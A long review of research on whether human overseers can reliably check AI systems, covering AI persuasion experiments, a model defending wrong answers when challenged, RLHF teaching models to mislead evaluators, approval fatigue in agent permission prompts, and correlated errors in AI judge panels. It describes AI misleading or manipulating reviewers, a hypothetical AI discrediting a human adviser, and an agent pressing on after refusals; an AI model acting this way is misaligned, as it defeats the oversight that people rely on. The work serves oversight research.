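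A limit on chat messages may help mainly by making it feasible to check claims. At five minutes a claim, checking 37 claims takes about three hours, while checking 12 takes one. Reviewers who can't sense which claims are false need time and tools to find out, and these would probably protect them more than slower messages would, though the experiments didn't test this. A limit on chat messages also wouldn't help with a 200-page safety report, which can contain thousands of claims.

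### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so experiments on them can't show whether persuasion made anyone's judgment worse. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. The models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) and DeepSeek v3, are far behind current systems, but the design is still useful because it separates good influence from bad.

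Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with Claude or with a human who earned money by steering them to an assigned answer. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

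| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82% | 55% |
| With a human | 78% | 62% |

Quiz takers working alone got 70 per cent right. Claude therefore raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones. If it argued for each equally often, the people it advised would get about 69 per cent right, slightly less than those working alone. On these figures, listening to Claude improves accuracy only if it argues for the right answer more than about 55 per cent of the time. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek was no better than the humans at steering people to right answers but was better at steering them to wrong ones.

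Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Its success rate started about 13 percentage points above the humans' and fell by about one point with each question, almost entirely because people grew more resistant when it argued for wrong answers. People who stayed at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it became less willing to follow Claude afterwards. The same experience with a human partner made no difference. This is encouraging, but people can learn this way only if they sometimes notice that the AI is wrong.

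### Counting attempts to manipulate

A company might hope to protect its reviewers by testing whether a model uses underhand tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), examines this. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example through guilt or false urgency, and distinguishes it from persuasion by facts and sound reasons.

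One framework measures how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. Its developers applied it to Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who considered public policies, investments or food supplements. Two versions of the model had the same kind of hidden goal, but one had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics and the other had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

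In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second version's, but the two versions were about equally persuasive. Both were more persuasive than the cards. On investments, the more manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to stake money. On supplements, it reversed more people's views, while the less manipulative version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing ones.

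Participants changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or raised doubts about the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations. The model might, for example, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

A low count of manipulative phrases is weak evidence that a model can't sway its reviewers. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that a large number of factual claims persuades people more effectively than emotional tricks do, a reviewer watching for the tricks could miss a long, calm series of such claims, some of them false.

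### Would an overseer do better?

The participants in these experiments were members of the public with little at stake. A safety reviewer knows the subject, has more time, and is supposed to be suspicious. Each should help the reviewer resist persuasion, but the evidence differs on how much.

Expertise only partly protects people from being persuaded by a wrong answer. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then saw an AI assistant's answers, with citations to medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But the assistant was wrong in 48 cases where the physician had started with the right answer. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23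 where at least one did.

Those numbers are small, and the cases with plausible citations may have been harder. But these were specialists who had just examined the evidence, and the assistant wasn't trying to mislead them. An AI system that chose its citations to win approval could presumably do more harm. Safety reviewers do a fairly similar job, since they also judge whether the evidence supports a technical conclusion.

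Long experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were probably wrong more often than a real product's would be. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to check independently, which is a bad sign for oversight of systems with more expertise than their reviewers.

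A few lines of warning can make people harder for an AI to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the AI's effect on political attitudes by about half. In one of the two experiments, they also told some participants which side the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable further difference.

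To reduce an AI's influence, a warning has to disclose the AI's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which a prominent "AI-generated" label made no difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with one. When participants also read the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to persuade them and hide that goal, support still rose, but by only 6.3 points.

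Overseers could receive the same kind of disclosure about any AI system that briefs them. A disclosure about a misaligned system would be harder to write, because nobody may know its goals. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also suspect that disclosures will become less effective as people get used to them, and a reviewer might see the same one every working day.

Neither study shows that warnings improve judgment. The political questions had no right answers, so warned participants may have become better at spotting weak arguments or just harder to persuade. A reviewer who only became harder to persuade would reject more safe systems as well as more unsafe ones.

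Researchers have rarely tested AI persuasion on people who have time to think and colleagues to consult, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Participants in all these persuasion experiments decided alone, typically within minutes. Liu and colleagues also banned web searches, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't let participants leave the browser window. A reviewer who can rerun a test or ask a sceptical colleague should be harder to mislead than these results imply. Consulting colleagues helps less if they all get their facts from the same AI-written briefing.

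### What long exposure does

Overseers may also be easier to persuade than strangers in a survey, because they can spend months working with an AI system that is usually right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

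When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed consistently helpful advisers 67 per cent of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful ones 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful ones 48 per cent, so they had not learned to tell the two apart. Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw mistakes. In a comparison with human advisers, a good record raised trust in the AI more than trust in the humans.

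Five conversations are much less exposure than months of daily work, and the best evidence on longer exposure suggests that AI persuasion has little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against their views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

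Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the one open conversation. The main reason seems to be that the hidden persuader had few opportunities to persuade, since 40 per cent of its users never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, their opinions moved by less than 0.1 of a point, so passing remarks from a familiar assistant had little effect even on the users who received them.

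This is more reassuring about voters than about overseers, because a voter has to mention economics before a chatbot can discuss it, while a safety reviewer who asks an AI system to summarise its test results has already raised the subject. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues during the first four weeks is closer to the reviewer's situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took a favourable view of it for some of them. In comparable units, the effect was about five times that of the eight-week campaign, and about 60 per cent of it remained three weeks later.

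Over longer periods, the effects mostly fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters for someone who reviews the same question every year, but it doesn't help if the reviewer approves a release on the afternoon of the conversation. The social media result suggests that waiting a week before the vote wouldn't be enough.

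### The dispute over AI advisers

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much power an AI system would gain by being a good adviser. The pessimistic case concerns systems much stronger than today's, which outperform people at every job that can be done remotely. Suppose such a system is trying to make a politician distrust a long-serving human adviser. It has already given months of surprising advice that turned out to be right, and the politician has suffered for ignoring some of it. The AI accuses the adviser in the same helpful tone it uses for everything else. A think-tank report and a staff memo seem to confirm the accusation, but both relied on the same AI. When the politician asks for arguments against the accusation, the AI offers the weakest ones it can find.

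On this view, the AI only has to convince someone who has good reasons to trust it of a slightly odd claim, not an obvious falsehood such as 1 + 1 = 3, so it doesn't need extraordinary eloquence. Officials who pause to question such a capable adviser may also fall behind rivals who don't.

Sceptics reply that officials have always relied on biased advisers. Technical experts exaggerate the dangers in their own field or let their politics influence their advice, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived. They would worry more if events became too complicated for officials to follow the arguments, even with help from rival advisers, and if the simple default choices were also disastrous. They add that developers probably won't let AI systems say whatever they like on the most important questions, such as whether those systems are misaligned.

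The pessimists answer that a biased human adviser reaches only a few decision-makers, who still mostly judge the advice for themselves, whereas one AI system could advise much of a government and also summarise the objections to its own advice. The disagreement is partly about what counts as persuasion. A sceptic can accept that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to such a system, and still call this deference to competence rather than persuasion.

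Participants who got feedback learned to distrust a bad adviser, so the experiments support the sceptics where people soon find out whether the advice was good, and the pessimists where they don't. The hardest case would be an AI system that is reliable on everything its overseers can check and misleading on one thing they can't. A reviewer who has watched a model fix a thousand bugs has excellent evidence that it can fix bugs, but little reason to believe it when it blames a failed safety test on the testing software.

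## Studies of people who check and approve AI work

Reviewers who doubt an AI system's answer often start by questioning the system. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues studied what happens next. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, they logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group staff who were using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Many of the consultants challenged GPT-4's suggestions or asked it to justify them.

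GPT-4 tended to defend its original recommendation, and did so more intensely as the consultants pushed harder. At first it added statistics that supported its answer. If a consultant persisted, its replies shifted to apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but its conclusion stayed the same. When consultants asked further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. In one reply, it blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data.

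The consultants chose when to question the model and how hard, so the study can't show that questioning caused the persuasion. They may have questioned the weakest answers hardest, and longer conversations leave more room for every kind of tactic. A better test would start from the same wrong answer each time, randomly assign people to challenge it or move on, and count how many end up accepting it, a figure Walsh doesn't report.

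The size of the study is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. Perhaps only 72 of them tried to check the model's work, but neither account explains the difference. Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, doubts the researchers' assumption that the business case has one correct answer. If it doesn't, a model that stands by its recommendation isn't obviously doing anything wrong.

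Downes also points out that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with a current model. The newer models that out-argued champion debaters had instructions to persuade, so those experiments don't show whether a newer model would defend its own mistakes to someone checking them.

Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the first system's output. The consultants study tested neither remedy, but another team has tested checking facts outside the chat.

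### Judges who know the system is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments in which people judged a model's answers to difficult two-option questions. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on what they already knew.

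In the first experiment, 192 online workers answered four questions each. They made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 Turbo freely, and gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each option. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55 to 71 per cent, but they could have scored 75 per cent by copying its answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong, where oversight matters most. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating.

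Participants got 72 of those 192 questions right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

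In the second experiment, people had much more time and could look things up. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they made a guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The list didn't help participants, who averaged 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 75 per cent. Experts later judged that only about 40 per cent of GPT-4's research questions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people researched the same questions with no AI help and also averaged 73 per cent. Two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment and two did worse than nearly all of them, so the average of such a small group is only a rough guide.

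Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims behind it. A wrong answer can contain nine true statements and one false one, and someone who checks three of the ten will probably find that all three are true. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't get rid of the problem.

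In both experiments people committed to a guess before they saw the model's answer, a common recommendation for keeping reviewers independent. This didn't protect them much, perhaps because their guesses were little better than chance and gave them no reason to resist the model's answer. Experts might be more likely to keep their first opinion.

Earlier research had been more hopeful. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They attribute the participants' success to answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know, and it doesn't involve spotting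 the model's mistakes.

### When ratings reward convincing answers

Reviewers' mistakes can also change the system under review, because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) demonstrates the danger. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks, although nobody had set out to train a misleading model. Evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer, and the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

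The models Wen and colleagues used are now very old, and later research bears on their result only indirectly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites two relevant studies. In one, people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. The other found real conversations with Claude that drew users' beliefs, values or actions further from reality, yet the users rated them favourably. Both studies suggest that ratings can still reward the wrong behaviour, but neither measures whether current training has made current models harder to check.

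Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the same could happen with AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve nearly everything, the training will reinforce actions they approved without reading.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they do anything risky. These reviewers can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They can also develop approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people approving so often that they stop paying close attention. Over months or years, they may lose skill and become worse at spotting mistakes, because only supervising gives them less practice at the work. Mitchell and colleagues trace this last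 idea to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to step in as a system does more by itself.

The largest measurement of how well people review an agent's actions comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and partway through each tester's session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

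Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would explain the fall, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have read the least carefully from the start.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It therefore had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers were also working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers whose own files are at risk. Even so, the testers caught only one in seven of the commands, so real users could do much better and still be poor reviewers.

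Real users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests, up from the 93 per cent Anthropic reported earlier. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no, though the two figures aren't really comparable because people often reject a plan just to ask for something different.

Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic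 approval. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as trust. Experienced users may have good reason to trust the agent, but people may also approve requests out of habit, tiredness or a need to keep the work moving. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. Someone in that position may well conclude that refusing is pointless.

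People outside the software industry are also lenient. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved these seven 40 per cent of the time, or 32 per cent excluding a harmless call to the airport that nearly everyone allowed.

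Yan also tested standing rules, which should in principle reduce fatigue. Before the day began, some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, deferring most decisions, and then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions the assistant asked them about. Overall they blocked about 40 per cent of unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no rules and decided every case, though Yan assigned some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, but the study doesn't test this. Participants reported feeling similarly in control in every version, so a reviewer's feeling of control is poor evidence of actual control.

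### What the reviewer gets to see

A careful reviewer can still approve a bad action if the request leaves out the facts that make it bad. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

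*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used such cases to compare four approval screens. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. The fourth screen showed the same facts as the third, but put the user's original instruction first and combined the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do.

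| What the screen showed | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Gap, in points | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 92% | 55% | 37 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 90% | 43% | 47 | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instruction and full log | 88% | 33% | 55 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 86% | 24% | 62 | 33 seconds |

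Better information helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones, rather than just making them stricter. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the further gain from organising those facts could be due to chance. Organising them brought no gain when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fuller screens.

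Real reviewers would probably do worse than these volunteers, who had good reason to stay suspicious because half the requests they saw were dangerous. The fourth screen also depends on software that traces where each file came from, which detected 89 per cent of violations in a separate test. A reviewer would get no warning about the rest, and might be less careful after seeing a screen without warnings.

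Reading also takes time. At 39 seconds a decision, a developer who gets 100 requests a day would spend 65 minutes on them. Anthropic says developers can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions daily, so at the upper end, reviewing them properly would take up much of the working day. Asking about fewer actions and showing more about each would make better use of a reviewer's time.

### Testing whether a reviewer still reviews

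Developers sometimes rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. An outside team reviewed one that Google DeepMind had published. Part of the argument relied on the assumption that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the team found no worked examples, case studies or data to support this assumption, though that doesn't mean the oversight was bad.

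The most direct way to find out whether a reviewer catches bad requests is to plant some. A company mixes requests it knows are bad into the reviewer's normal work, blocks them from taking effect, and counts how many the reviewer refuses. It must also count refusals of good requests, because someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the planted ones.

A handful of planted errors isn't enough to show that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still have a true catch rate as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Catching thirty out of thirty would raise that lower limit to about 90 per cent. A company could reach thirty planted errors by pooling several reviewers' results, but the average might then hide one reviewer who never reads the work.

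The planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes that the system makes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on errors from an independent source. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer misses both kinds equally often. If the reviewer misses 20 per cent of the independent errors but 50 per cent of the system's own, the ratio is 2.5, and a test using only the independent errors would make the reviewer look far better than they are. The system's own errors are hard to find, however. A company would need to check a sample of its work more slowly and thoroughly, or wait for the errors to cause trouble.

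Anthropic's figures allow a similar calculation for a human and an automated check working together. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the automated check's, they would have caught about 16. Adding a human reviewer would therefore have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. In practice, a reviewer who saw only the requests that passed the automated check might have fewer to review and pay more attention to each, or might assume they were all safe. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

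Override rates, meaning how often a reviewer says no, are much easier to collect but harder to interpret. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses 0.5 per cent of them. A reviewer who refuses 3 per cent of requests at random looks six times as strict but approves 97 per cent of the dangerous ones. A low override rate is worrying when other evidence shows that the system makes more mistakes than the reviewer refuses, or when the rate falls while the system's error rate stays the same.

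Review time is best used to check whether a review could have happened at all. Someone who approves a 1,200-word log after 20 seconds can't have read it, since most people would need about five minutes. A long review time doesn't prove that someone read the log, because a reviewer can leave a window open during lunch. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action took about eight seconds per decision, which is enough to read a one-line description but not to investigate anything. The expected time should therefore be based on how long competent people take to do the same check properly, not on the average for current reviewers, who may all be rushing.

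Kasneci and Kasneci suggest making reviewers explain their decisions in their own words. A second person could then see whether the reviewer had understood the case. Writing an explanation would also be harder to do without thinking than clicking a button, unless reviewers had an AI system write it for them.

### Shifts, and reviewers who want the work done

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and helping them keep the skills that working with AI would otherwise erode. In Tirole's model, supervisors are rotated for a different reason, to break up favours between people who expect to meet again. Rotation to protect attention might happen after an hour, long before anyone could form such a relationship.

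These proposals draw on decades of research into other kinds of automation, but no one appears to have tested them on people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic's results suggest that shifts alone wouldn't be enough. Even if fatigue caused the catch rate's entire fall from 17 to 5 per cent, replacing every reviewer before their fiftieth request would only keep the rate near 17 per cent, and reviewers would still miss about five dangerous commands in six. A new reviewer also wouldn't have seen the agent's earlier steps and would need a good record of them, because in Hossain and colleagues' cases those steps often made a request dangerous.

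Having someone other than the person who benefits do the review is another plausible idea that has not been tested directly. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. For a developer with a five o'clock deadline, every refusal causes a delay, while the harm from a bad approval may never happen or may fall on someone else. A colleague with no stake in the deadline would find it easier to refuse.

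Having no stake in the work doesn't make people careful. The testers in Anthropic's study had no project of their own to finish, yet they approved most of the dangerous commands. They also had nothing to lose by approving them. Paying people for accuracy can give them something to lose, but the bonus in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment didn't stop participants from growing more confident in wrong answers. An outside reviewer may also know less about what the user wanted, and so block useful work or miss an action that only the user would recognise as wrong.

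A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign developers to review either their own agent's actions or a colleague's, plant the same errors in both, and compare how many good and bad requests each group approved. They could also vary shift length.

Anthropic's automated check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. This is meant to stop the agent from talking the check into a bad decision, so that it will "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". A human reviewer could similarly decide from the record before reading the agent's explanation. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. The early guesses in Recchia and colleagues' experiments don't properly test deciding from the record first, because participants made them before seeing any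 evidence.

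## Measurements of panels that evaluate AI systems and AI research

Reviewers who decide without seeing each other's verdicts can still all make the same mistake. To measure how often this happens, many reviewers must judge the same cases. The best data come from AI models that grade other models' answers and from scientists who review papers for AI conferences.

### The case for AI juries

Developers often use a language model to grade what other models write, because simple software can't reliably tell whether a free-form answer is right, and human graders are slow and expensive. In 2024 the usual judge was OpenAI's GPT-4, which was costly and tended to favour its own answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel of three small models from different companies. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more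 closely than GPT-4 did and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. It also showed less favouritism than individual judges.

These results support using cheap, varied judges more than they support voting. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human graders and 1 is perfect agreement, the panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 on the three sets. The best single member on each set scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87. GPT-4 scored 0.63 on the first set, and its score rose to 0.73 when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink.

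### Nine judges on the same thousand questions

To find out how much information a panel adds, Kohli gave nine models from seven developers the same questions, 1,000 from each of three datasets. In the main dataset, each question asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

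Kohli marked every answer right or wrong, then correlated the mistakes of each of the 36 pairs of models. A correlation of 0 means that one model's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that both make mistakes on exactly the same questions. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. At that average, the formula for the effective number of votes gives nine judges the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes.

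Kohli also simulated a panel of nine independent judges, using each model's record on easy, medium and hard questions but drawing the nine votes separately. The simulated majority was right about 94 per cent of the time on the main dataset, compared with 72.0 per cent for the real panel. The last row below comes from an extra test in which the models chose between two AI-written answers.

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective votes |
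|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set of sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Second set of sentence pairs | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better AI answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel barely beat its best member on the first task and did worse on the other three. But a developer needs an answer key to know which member is best, and a panel offers some protection against picking a bad one. The weakest judge got only 64 per cent of the main questions right.

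All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the main questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1 per cent) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong. Some of the mistakes are debatable, because people also disagreed about many of these questions. But even on questions where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine models provided only 2.67 effective votes.

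Using judges from different companies did not remove the correlation between them. Pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for pairs from the same company. Only two of the 36 pairs came from the same company, so this comparison is weak evidence, but the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven supplied 1.93 effective votes.

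More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's score on the main questions from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. Across all four tasks, the stable methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. Giving less weight to judges that made the same mistakes closed 21 per cent of the gap on one task but did worse than a simple vote on another. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly worsened the average correlation, raising it to 0.456.

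### The estimate for human panels

On the same three datasets, Kohli estimates that a human panel would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. This estimate is weak because it comes from pooled labels, not identified people. Kohli built imaginary panels by drawing ten labels at random for each question from the totals for the 100 people, so one member's labels can come from a different person on each question. The method can suggest how ten strangers would do on average, but not how ten colleagues with the same training would do, because the totals hide any mistakes peculiar to such a group.

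The people also supplied the answer key. If most of them made the same mistake, it was scored as the correct answer, and a model that avoided it lost a mark. This makes human errors look less correlated than they may be. The imaginary panels also had ten members while the AI panel had nine, but correcting for this wouldn't change much, since nine people with the same correlations would supply 3.9 to 5.5 effective votes.

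### Shared mistakes in other studies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger comparison, also found that models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern has continued, replacing a panel's members with better models would make each member more accurate but reduce what it adds to the others.

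Shared mistakes also bias the grades that models give each other. A judge that would get a question wrong itself marks the same wrong answer as right and the correct answer as wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A company testing its newest model may not have a stronger judge, so its panel could miss a mistake that all the models make and mark down an answer that only the new model got right.

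Studies from 2026 mostly agree that adding models brings little benefit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, applied Kohli's measure to 32 judges and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no jury significantly better than its best single judge on any of seven datasets.

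The estimate of "about two votes" depends on how it is measured. Li and colleagues also found that 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would reproduce the spread of human opinion as closely as the 32 models did. A third measure, of how varied the models' departures from human opinion were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. They also found that the most accurate models didn't make the best panel. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest members with much weaker but less similar models raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding the right replacements required an answer key, which a panel judging a new kind of danger wouldn't have.

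Two other studies are more favourable to mixed panels. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the average error correlation was 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 for different models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. On a set of competition mathematics problems, mixed panels beat repeated answers from one model by 12 to 17 percentage points. A study of legal questions, *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), reports 91.9 per cent accuracy for a mixed panel and 87.2 per cent for the best single-model panel. These results are compatible with Kohli's, because a mixed panel can be clearly better than one model voting several times and still no better than its best member.

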